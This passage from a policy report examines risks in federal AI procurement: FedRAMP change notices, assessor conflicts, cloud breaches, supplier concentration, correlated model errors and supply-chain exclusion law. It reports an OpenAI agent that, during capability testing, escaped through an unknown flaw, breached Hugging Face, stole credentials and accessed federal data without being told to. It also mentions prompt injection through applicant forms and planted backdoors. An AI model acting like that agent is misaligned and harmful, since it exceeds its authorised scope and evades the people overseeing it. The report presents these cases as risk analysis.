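| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to a new service | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving to a different cloud host, or adding an AI feature that trains on federal data | Notify customers at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before, then report after finishing and after checking the result |
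| Change of class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

FedRAMP asks for advance approval of changes only in special cases, such as when a provider is under a corrective action plan, a formal agreement to fix problems. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change first and send the notices later. These rules already apply to companies seeking a 20x certification and will start to apply to most other providers during 2027.

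If the claims contractor adds a new model on the same cloud, it has 10 business days after finishing the change to notify the agency, so officers could use the model for two weeks before their managers hear of it. If the contractor instead began sending claims to a different AI company, the change would probably count as transformative, and the agency would get about six weeks' warning. FedRAMP sorts these changes mainly by what happens to the data, so a new model running on the same machines counts as the smaller change even if it gives worse advice on the same files.

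FedRAMP gives no example of a developer retraining a model without changing the model's name. A provider could plausibly treat such retraining as one of the "normal fixes and improvements" that need no notice. OpenAI thought its sycophantic GPT-4o update too minor to announce, so it might well have classed that update as routine.

There is a good case for letting providers make changes without waiting for a signature, since the wait can leave a known security flaw unfixed. But the agency then bears the risk. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* tells officials who authorize a service to account for the chance that the provider will change it. An official can do that for the claims assistant only if someone at the agency keeps testing its answers.

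### Whether the approval covers the model

An official who sees a platform listed as authorized in FedRAMP's marketplace can conclude that it is safe to use on disability claims only if the approval covers everything the claims pass through, the assessor was free to report problems, the service has changed little since the assessment, and someone tested how the model behaves.

The security assessment covers the model at least partly, because the computers it runs on handle federal data when it processes the claims. If another company runs the model, though, the contractor can list it as a third-party resource. The contractor must then document how and why it uses the service and what it does to limit the harm if something goes wrong. This rule does not require anyone to examine how the developer trained the model, so tampering before release could easily go unnoticed.

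Hackers can breach an approved platform through a weakness outside the boundary that its security approval covers. In 2023 Chinese state hackers stole email from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials. They got in through GCC, a Microsoft cloud for government that FedRAMP had already approved, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that reported to the Department of Homeland Security, found in 2024 that the hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof that a user had logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for government email too. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key. The board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture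 was inadequate.

An assessor studying the government service would have had little reason to look at a consumer key. Today's scope rule covers anything likely to affect the data's confidentiality, which would include the key, but only if somebody realised it could open government mailboxes. The board also recommended special FedRAMP reviews of approved services after serious incidents. The State Department discovered the theft because it had paid for more detailed logs than most customers had. A benefits agency that cannot read the contractor's logs would have to rely on the contractor to monitor them.

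Security plans can also leave out important facts about the people who run a system. Burke (2025) reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that, for nearly a decade, engineers in China had helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems by giving instructions to American "digital escorts". The escorts had security clearances but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was malicious.

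Microsoft said it had disclosed the practice to the government. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way in, the plan included a few paragraphs on the use of escorts to accompany staff who had not passed screening, but it omitted that these staff could be foreign citizens working abroad. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, blamed a failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question". Microsoft said it had monitored the sessions closely and has since stopped using engineers in China for this work.

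ProPublica's reporting shows an opportunity for espionage but does not establish that anyone used it. The Pentagon changed its rules in response to the risk. *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation* (Dudley, 2025) reports that only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on the Pentagon's cloud systems, and that escorts must understand the technology they supervise.

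### When the vendor pays the assessor

The company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, which a former GSA official compared to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Companies in other industries also pay their own auditors, and the arrangement does not prove that any particular assessment is wrong. But an assessor that upsets a client may lose the next contract, and FedRAMP was concerned enough about this to encourage assessors to pass on criticisms in confidence.

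The best-documented case is GCC High, a more protected Microsoft cloud that the Justice Department authorized in early 2020. FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. ProPublica found that Microsoft never supplied the detail reviewers wanted, even for email, where they had chosen to start. Kratos, an assessment firm, had officially recommended the product, but a former reviewer said that Kratos and another assessment firm, Coalfire, privately admitted they could not get enough information to assess it properly.

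Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft says it gave reviewers comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for assessors who meet ethical and contractual standards. It also says assessors should record any problem as a formal finding so that the provider can fix it.

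FedRAMP did hear about the difficulties through the private channel. It ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of staff time and 18 detailed technical sessions. But agencies were already using GCC High, and both Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. In 2024 a new team examined only two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies that already relied on the system.

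A more independent assessor would not have solved the whole problem, because FedRAMP has difficulty rejecting a product once several departments depend on it. This is also the best argument for 20x. A five-year review lets a product spread before anyone has finished checking it. A faster review could let FedRAMP decide while agencies can still choose another product.

The people being assessed can deceive even an honest, well-paid assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee, accusing her of hiding a cloud platform's faults from assessors and telling others to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, said it had reported the matter to the government itself. FedRAMP's instruction to inspect working systems as well as paperwork should make such deception harder.

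FedRAMP has few people to check the assessors' work. It has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and describes its support staff as an "absolute minimum". If 24 people each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, they could complete about 90 reviews a year as long as its first review of GCC High. FedRAMP hopes to certify thousands of services, which it can do only if automated evidence and outside assessors replace most of its own reviewing. Former employees told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says its oversight is stronger than before.

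### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A 20x service gets an independent assessment every year, and its provider keeps measuring its security in between. That is better than a long report that nobody reads again, but attackers can still find and exploit flaws between assessments. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica story on Techdirt. A manager said the model was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could fix them. The flaws were already in the software, so earlier assessments of SharePoint had presumably missed them.

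A patch also protects a system only once someone installs it. DiMolfetta reported in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (2026) that hackers who broke into an FBI system may have seen employees' private details. The bureau's cyber chief said a contractor had not installed an available patch. A yearly assessment can show that a contractor has a good patching procedure, but not that someone followed it on a given day. The continuous measurements in 20x might reveal a missed patch if they cover the affected machine, but someone would still have to act on them.

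Agencies may also hear about fewer incidents than before. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers no longer have to report a potential loss of data security. They must report an incident only if it affects the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, or is likely to. This should spare agencies many trivial alerts, but the provider is the first to judge what is likely. An update that made the claims assistant omit medical conditions might never count as a reportable incident, because the original files would still be confidential and unaltered.

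### What the security review does not test

FedRAMP's scope rule concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A platform could encrypt every claim, keep intruders out and never suffer an outage, yet recommend refusing half the applicants who qualify. The security review might not reveal this. Perplexity's certified product carries another risk because it searches the live web. The pages it reads may be untrustworthy even if the server is secure, and an attacker could hide instructions to the model in one of them.

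GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information they need to decide. In 2024, by contrast, the White House had described FedRAMP as an expert programme that should validate companies' security claims. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do thorough reviews, so they may rely on the vendor's statements and on assessors the vendor pays.

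FedRAMP also bars an agency from requiring more material from a certified provider than FedRAMP itself requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The agency can still ask questions about the existing material. FedRAMP describes the rule as a limit on extra *security* requirements, so it should not block a request for a model card under OMB's rules on truthfulness and neutrality. It might block a request for the results of hijacking tests, because hijacking is a security matter. The benefits agency can avoid this uncertainty by running such tests itself, if its contract allows that.

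The approval is still useful because it gives an agency reason to think that a provider has basic protections, and it saves a small office from checking another company's server rooms. The official who signs the authorization for the claims assistant also needs results on real claims, a count of serious omissions, and a record of what happened when testers hid instructions in an applicant's form.

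### The Hugging Face breach and the gateway attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. In July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal databases and the credentials that services use to log in to each other (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)), and the agent turned out to be OpenAI's.

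OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. DiMolfetta writes that the agent reached the public internet through an unknown flaw in an internal package-management service, which supplies software components. It took over another company's system for running code and used that as a base. Then it exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, obtained credentials and moved through the network for days, looking for answers to its test. Nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. In its August report on the breach, OpenAI said that several agents had worked together and blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*.

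No federal system was involved in that breach, but former officials and security experts doubted that an agency would have fared better. Leslie Nielsen, the security chief at the email company Mimecast, said a contractor may keep its federal and commercial systems apart, but the same employees can often log in to both. An intruder with one employee's password might then be able to enter either system, even if only one is inside the authorization boundary. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the federal cybersecurity agency, thought an incident could begin with authorized security testing that went wrong. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor put the chance of a comparable federal incident at seven in ten, though that is one executive's estimate and she gave no time limit.

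According to a September report on a disclosure by OpenAI, the company's agents accessed Census and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

Most of the people DiMolfetta interviewed in August did not think agencies needed a completely new approach to security. The agent found exposed systems, stole credentials and moved between connected networks, as human hackers do, but faster and without breaks. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, argued that telling an agent not to do something is too weak a safeguard, and that separate controls should physically stop it from reaching systems it should not access. For the claims assistant, this would mean giving it an account that can read only one applicant's file at a time.

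Attackers can also get in through shared software. A gateway is a program that passes an application's requests to several companies' models, so that a contractor can switch between them. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. The releases collected passwords and cloud keys from the computers that installed them. A gateway is an attractive target because it usually holds the keys to every model account and every prompt passes through it. A contractor could use a certified cloud and an untampered model and still have its claims data stolen through the gateway. Waiting a few days to install new releases, unless they fix an urgent flaw, gives other people time to notice a bad one.

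### Maven and what a model developer knows

A model developer may know little about an agency's work, just as the agency may know little about the developer's training data. The Pentagon uses Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

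Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public cannot tell whether Claude contributed.

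When a contractor runs the platform, the model's developer could be unaware of how the model is used. The platform's operator picks the documents and decides what happens to the answer. If the logs stay on a classified network, the developer's staff may never see a prompt. Even with the logs, they might find only a request to summarise a report, with no sign that the summary would help someone choose a target. This makes it hard for a developer to enforce limits on use, which Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over.

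The same gap could affect the claims assistant. Suppose the developer finds that its model tends to miss conditions mentioned late in a long medical file. The developer can warn its customer, the contractor, but does not know that a benefits agency uses the model to help decide claims. If the contractor does not pass on the warning, the officers will keep trusting the summaries.

### Moving the claims assistant onto the agency's own machines

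The benefits agency could remove several of these companies by downloading an open-weight model and running it in its own data centre. FedRAMP would then have little to do with it. Software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's systems is outside the programme's scope, and the same presumably applies to a downloaded model. The agency's official would still have to sign an authorization to operate, but with no certification to rely on and no cloud host to inherit controls from. (If the agency rented a certified cloud instead, it could inherit the host's controls, but the model would still be its own responsibility.)

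One server might provide enough computing power. At 100,000 claims a year, the agency handles about 400 each working day. If an average file is 30,000 tokens, the model has to read 12 million tokens a day. A server that reads 2,000 tokens a second would finish in 100 minutes, plus the time needed to write the summaries. The agency would also need a spare server in case the first one failed. It would have more trouble finding specialists to install patches, watch the logs and answer the phone when the assistant stops working.

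The table shows what would happen to the main risks. The entries are inferences from who would control each part.

| Risk | After the move |
|---|---|
| A supplier changes the model without notice | Gone, because only the agency can replace its copy |
| A supplier withdraws the model | Gone for the copy the agency has |
| Another company's staff read the claims | Gone if agency employees run the system; a contractor with administrator access could still read them |
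| Planted behaviour or poor training data | Stays in the weights |
| An applicant's form contains hidden instructions | Stays, and the agency has to provide its own filters |
| A malicious release of a library or gateway | Stays, and the agency has to notice it |
| Somebody misses a security patch | Stays, and may grow if the agency has fewer specialists than the cloud company |
| An intruder enters through an old agency network | Grows if the new server connects to that network |

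Running the model on its own servers would help the agency most if its main worry was that a supplier might change or withdraw the model. It would do little to reduce wrong answers, because the same weights make much the same mistakes wherever they run. If the agency's networks are poorly separated, moving claims data out of a well-run cloud could even make the data less safe. The agency might do better to keep the hosted service for daily work and store a tested open-weight model as a reserve, with a practice run every few months to check that staff can still start it.

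## How one supplier's failure reaches many agencies

A reserve model would keep the benefits agency working if its usual supplier failed. But if other agencies depend on the same supplier and have no reserve, one fault could stop work at all of them.

A cascade is a failure that passes from one system to the next because each relies on the one before. For example, a power cut might stop a cloud company's computers, then the model running on them, then an agency's claims assistant that uses the model. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at the same time because they share a component. One event can be both, as when the same power cut also stops the services of nine other agencies that rely on those computers.

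Market concentration, in which a few suppliers make most of the sales, makes large common-cause failures more likely. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In an analysis focused on the federal statistical agencies, Webb found that one vendor's products made up 46 per cent of purchased AI uses. That share alone adds 2,116 to the total, which is enough to exceed the threshold. Webb attributes this to the timing of FedRAMP approvals rather than to a deliberate choice. The figure comes from inventories that count uses rather than spending, so it is only a rough guide to market share.

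Contractors' market shares can make agencies look less dependent on a single supplier than they are. Ten agencies might buy from ten different contractors that all send requests to the same model.

### Three failures in a small network

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, treat the AI industry as a network in which each point is an organisation and each link is a relationship, such as one company supplying another. A small invented network shows how failures could spread through government:

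- Contractor A runs the benefits agency's claims assistant and a health agency's call-centre chatbot.
- Contractor B runs a tool that sorts letters for a tax agency.
- Both contractors use the same model on the same cloud.
- A payments office has a fraud-screening tool that reads the claims assistant's summaries.

Suppose the cloud company's data centre loses power at 10 am. The model stops, and the assistant, the chatbot and the letter sorter fail within seconds. The fraud-screening tool keeps running, but by the afternoon it has no new summaries to process. Everyone notices, and when the power returns, staff can start on the backlog.

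How many agencies a security breach affects depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who steals contractor A's cloud keys can read disability claims and call transcripts, but not the tax agency's letters. An attacker who gets the cloud company's own keys might read all three. Because the systems keep working, the theft could go unnoticed for weeks, and changing the keys does not get the data back.

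A wrong answer spreads when another system uses it as input. Suppose an applicant's form lists diabetes and heart failure, but a new version of the model leaves heart failure out of the summary. The fraud-screening tool compares the summary with the applicant's hospital bills, finds treatment for a heart condition the summary doesn't mention, and flags the claim as suspicious. An investigator then suspends the payments. Even if the developer fixes the model a week later, the flag stays in the applicant's file, so the agency has to trace every record based on the faulty summaries.

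An officer who read the original form could stop this at the first step, but agencies may not have enough officers. An Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

### How availability adds up

Suppose the claims assistant needs five suppliers to be working at once, and each is available 99.9 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the assistant's availability is

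0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

A year has 8,760 hours, so the assistant is down for about 44 of them, although each supplier is down for less than nine.

If all five suppliers used one data centre and failed only when it did, the assistant would also be down for less than nine hours. Sharing a component can therefore make one agency's service more reliable, even though a failure of that component would also disrupt every other agency that depends on it.

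If ten services depend on one model that is available 99.5 per cent of the time, all ten stop together for about 44 hours a year. If each had its own independent supplier with the same availability, the chance of all ten being down at a given moment would be 0.005¹⁰, or about one in 10²³. There would be about 428 hours a year when at least one service was down, but only about ten when two or more were down together. The total loss is 438 service-hours a year in both cases, but with independent suppliers, an agency whose service has failed can usually get help from one whose service is still running.

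The same reasoning applies to a backup model. Two independent models, each available 99.5 per cent of the time, would both be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If 0.1 percentage points of each model's 0.5 per cent downtime came from outages at a shared data centre, they would both be down for nearly nine hours a year. An agency that pays for a second model should find out whether it runs in the same data centre as the first.

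### Outages in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent common-cause failure came from security software, not AI. CrowdStrike makes software that protects computers from intruders and regularly downloads small files describing new attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty file that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had been affected. Many crashed before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public that day.

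Some CrowdStrike customers stayed a version or two behind on the main software as a precaution. That setting did not cover the small files that caused the outage, so their machines crashed too. An agency faces the same risk if it keeps a model's weights fixed but lets the vendor change the filters around it.

The October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was a cascade of failures, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Late on 19 October, two programs in Virginia were updating the internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's own services use. The slower program overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. The faster program then deleted the old list as out of date, so nothing could find the database.

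Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half. Amazon's system for managing its physical servers needs regular contact with each one, which it had lost because it relied on the database. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, and engineers had no established procedure for this. After they fixed it, a backlog of network settings left some new servers without a connection. Automatic health checks then failed on working equipment and took it out of service.

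A smaller fault that night shows how an invalid response can do more damage than no response. Amazon's support site switched to another region, as designed, and could bypass its account-information system if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid responses, which the site accepted, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours.

The outage also affected some customers in other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's Redshift database in every region could not run queries with one type of login, because a defect made Redshift check those logins in Virginia. An agency could have chosen a data centre in Oregon without knowing that these logins depended on Virginia.

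The AI company Perplexity blamed its disruption on Amazon Web Services (AWS) (Insurance Journal, 2025), and users lost access to ChatGPT at around the same time (SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline*, 2025). The AWS outage also affected British government services, including Gov.uk (AfroTech's *AWS outage disrupts millions of users worldwide*). Many government departments use Amazon's cloud (OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, 2025), but AWS did not list the affected customers, and the effect on US federal agencies is unclear.

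The closest AI case came on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Washington time, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. Claude's errors began at about 9:23 am and Grok's at 9:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. A routing error then kept some users out of ChatGPT from 10:43 to 11:17. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages of a single service are common but that it was unusual for all three to fail at once.

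The three failures may have been partly connected. SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026), and that data centre is also in Memphis. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a site. A shared building would explain why Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, though not OpenAI's routing error. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI has confirmed this explanation.

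The three outages may also have overlapped by chance. If each service were down at random for 0.5 per cent of the time, all three would be down together for only about four seconds a year. Real outages cluster in busy hours, so chance overlaps must be more common than that. Users who leave one failed service may also overload another, although no company reported this.

No public report appears to name a federal agency that lost service that morning. The Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil platform three days earlier. Until then, Google's Gemini had been the platform's only commercial model family, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). A Gemini failure before September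 could have left all of them without a chatbot. The military versions of these models may run on separate servers, in which case a commercial outage would not necessarily affect them.

A single fault in ordinary software has already closed federal offices, and intruders have used a stolen Microsoft key to open mailboxes at more than one department. The risk that one AI model's outage could stop several agencies at once is still an inference from how they buy AI, as is the risk that a wrong answer could pass from one agency's AI to another's. A wrong answer passed on this way would be the hardest of these failures to notice.

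### Why a second model catches fewer errors than expected

Agencies that use different models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used two public collections of answers, one from Hugging Face with 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and one called Helm with 71 models answering 14,042.

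When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them. They may have a common origin that a buyer would want to know about.

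Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and unrelated people would often choose them too. For an agency, though, it makes little difference whether two models share an error because they had similar training data or because the question is misleading, since the second model won't catch the first one's mistake in either case.

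The researchers also had 20 models rate job applicants. In a simulation, each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, but if one agency's model misjudges a claimant, another agency's model may do the same.

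Newer studies have found the same pattern on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not reliably pick out the correct answer.

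For numerical estimates, a standard formula converts shared error into a number of independent opinions:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of estimates, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between small models making rough estimates, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the same formula, their three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Forecasts from three people would be worth about 2.1 if their errors had a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy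 gives little reason to expect that better models have become more independent.

Suppose the claims assistant suggests the wrong decision on 5 per cent of 100,000 claims. The agency has a second model, also wrong on 5 per cent, decide every claim separately, and officers review any claim on which the two disagree. If the models' errors were independent, the second model would repeat only 250 of the first model's 5,000 mistakes, and officers would have a chance to catch the other 4,750.

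*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models related errors by giving each question a hidden difficulty score for each AI model, which errs when its score passes a threshold. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, the second model would repeat about 1,550 of the first model's 5,000 mistakes. The check would still be worth having because it would expose more than two-thirds of the errors, but it would miss six times as many as the simple calculation, which treats errors as unrelated, suggests.

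Choosing models that seem more different may slightly reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most diverse groups of models with equally capable groups. The diverse groups repeated the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A second model from an unrelated developer is more useful against backdoors than against ordinary mistakes. To catch ordinary mistakes, the agency might do better with a check that works differently, such as a simple program that lists the diagnosis codes on an applicant's form and alerts an officer if any are missing from the summary.

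### The case for a few large suppliers

Spreading work across many suppliers can increase total downtime, because small suppliers may be less reliable. Suppose ten small suppliers are each available 99 per cent of the time, and one large supplier is available 99.9 per cent. Ten services split among the small suppliers would lose 876 service-hours a year in total. If all ten used the large supplier, they would lose 88, but they would all be down at the same time.

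Large suppliers can also afford more engineers. Amazon's engineers found the faulty address record just after midnight on a Sunday night, 50 minutes after the failure began. A contractor with six engineers might have had no one awake. When a large cloud company patches its systems, every customer benefits. By contrast, hackers broke into an FBI system after one contractor missed a patch.

Agencies can also rely on a large supplier's own safeguards. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found that many Australian agencies list Microsoft's Copilot as a main AI tool and, by buying it under existing licences, benefit from Microsoft's work on data security and model integrity. That work does not establish whether Copilot suits a particular task, such as summarising a sensitive briefing.

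Kim and colleagues also found some support for concentration. In their simulated job market, employers did best when they all used the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

However, size does not guarantee good security, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed, and a large supplier is a more valuable target. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British finance, argues that when firms rely on the same few suppliers, choices that are reasonable for each firm create a weakness for all of them. Each firm picks the most reliable supplier without considering how failing together would harm the others.

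The risk of sharing a supplier depends largely on whether ten services failing at once would do more than ten times the harm of one failing. For disability claims it probably would not, if the outage lasts an afternoon and officers can catch up later. For emergency call centres it could, because each centre relies on its neighbours to take calls when its own system fails. Agencies could reasonably accept a dominant supplier for office work and still insist on a separate backup for emergency services. Buying from many small contractors that all use the same model would be worse than either, since the agencies would have the small firms' weaknesses and still fail together.

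### What agencies would need to record

Nobody outside government can say how many agencies would have to stop work if a particular model or data centre failed, and the government may not know either. The federal AI inventory is a poor guide. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that independent audits found substantial underreporting and inconsistent categories. An entry for Copilot lists Microsoft as the supplier, so a count of vendors would miss Copilot's dependence on OpenAI's models.

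Cen and colleagues have published a dataset, compiled from more than 13,000 public documents, that links about 9,700 organisations. It could help agencies trace links between large companies. But it leaves out private deals and is most complete for the big model developers, so it is unlikely to show, for example, which subcontractor scans disability forms.

OMB could add a few questions to the inventory form. For each system, an agency would report:

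- the model and version, and the company that trained it;
- the cloud company and data-centre region;
- any gateway or other software that handles every request;
- the reserve, and whether it uses any of the same suppliers;
- the other systems that read its output.

Analysts could then remove one supplier at a time from the map, count the services that would stop, and compare the prediction with the next real outage. The complete map would be useful to attackers, so OMB would have to restrict access to it. To test the case for relying on large suppliers, agencies would also need to record how many hours each supplier was down and how long it took to install urgent patches. If large suppliers did no better than small ones on either measure, agencies would have little reason to accept the risk of all failing together.

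The benefits agency can measure shared errors without waiting for OMB. It can run its 1,060 test claims through both the assistant's model and the proposed checker and count the claims that both get wrong. If each gets 5 per cent of the claims wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about three. If both are wrong on 16, the checker misses nearly a third of the assistant's mistakes.

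## Losing access to a model: bans, withdrawals and the legal meaning of supply chain risk

The big outages of 2025 and 2026 ended within a day. But an agency can also lose a model for weeks, or permanently, because someone decides to end its access, even if the model is working.

### Four ways access ends

The most ordinary way is retirement, which eventually ends even a pinned version. The supplier usually announces the date in advance.

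A supplier can also refuse a particular use while leaving the rest of the service running. Its usage policy may forbid the use, or the model may decline the request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

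The government, as the buyer, can ban a supplier, and the office that relies on the model may have no say. President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies in July.

Finally, another part of government can block a product for reasons unrelated to federal purchasing, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

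### The legal definitions

All four could be called supply chain risks in ordinary speech. Two sections of the U.S. Code use the phrase more narrowly, to mean the danger that someone will tamper with technology the government buys, and they let officials exclude a supplier for that reason. Section 3252 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) dates from 2010 and protects national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. Section 4713 of Title 41 (Public Contracts) comes from a 2018 law and covers information technology in general. The table sets out the parts of each definition.

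| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | Any stage from design to maintenance | The same, plus disposal and retirement |
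| To what | A national security system | Information technology, including all cloud services; telecommunications; other products with computing inside |
| With what aim | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
| Who can exclude a supplier | The secretaries of defense, the army, the navy and the air force | The head of any executive agency |

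Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the secretary must consult purchasing officials and then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress must receive a summary of the risk assessment and an explanation of why less intrusive measures would not be enough. The Pentagon's own regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Nobody has to hear the supplier's side first. The secretary can also keep the reasons secret if disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. In that case, neither GAO nor a federal court can review the exclusion in a bid protest, which is a challenge to how an agency awarded a contract.

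Section 4713 gives the supplier more protection. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend action because of a significant risk. The agency must then notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond. The agency's head can make the same two findings about necessity and milder measures, decide which purchases the exclusion covers and notify Congress only after these steps. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the head can exclude the supplier first and hear its objections afterwards. The head must review each exclusion every year, and the power expires at the end of 2033.

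Agencies cannot use section 4713 against an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. An agency that wanted to exclude a Chinese developer under that section would need further evidence of risk.

Under either law, an agency can exclude a company from the purchases concerned and tell its contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor for those purchases. Neither law lists a power to stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

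### "All lawful uses"

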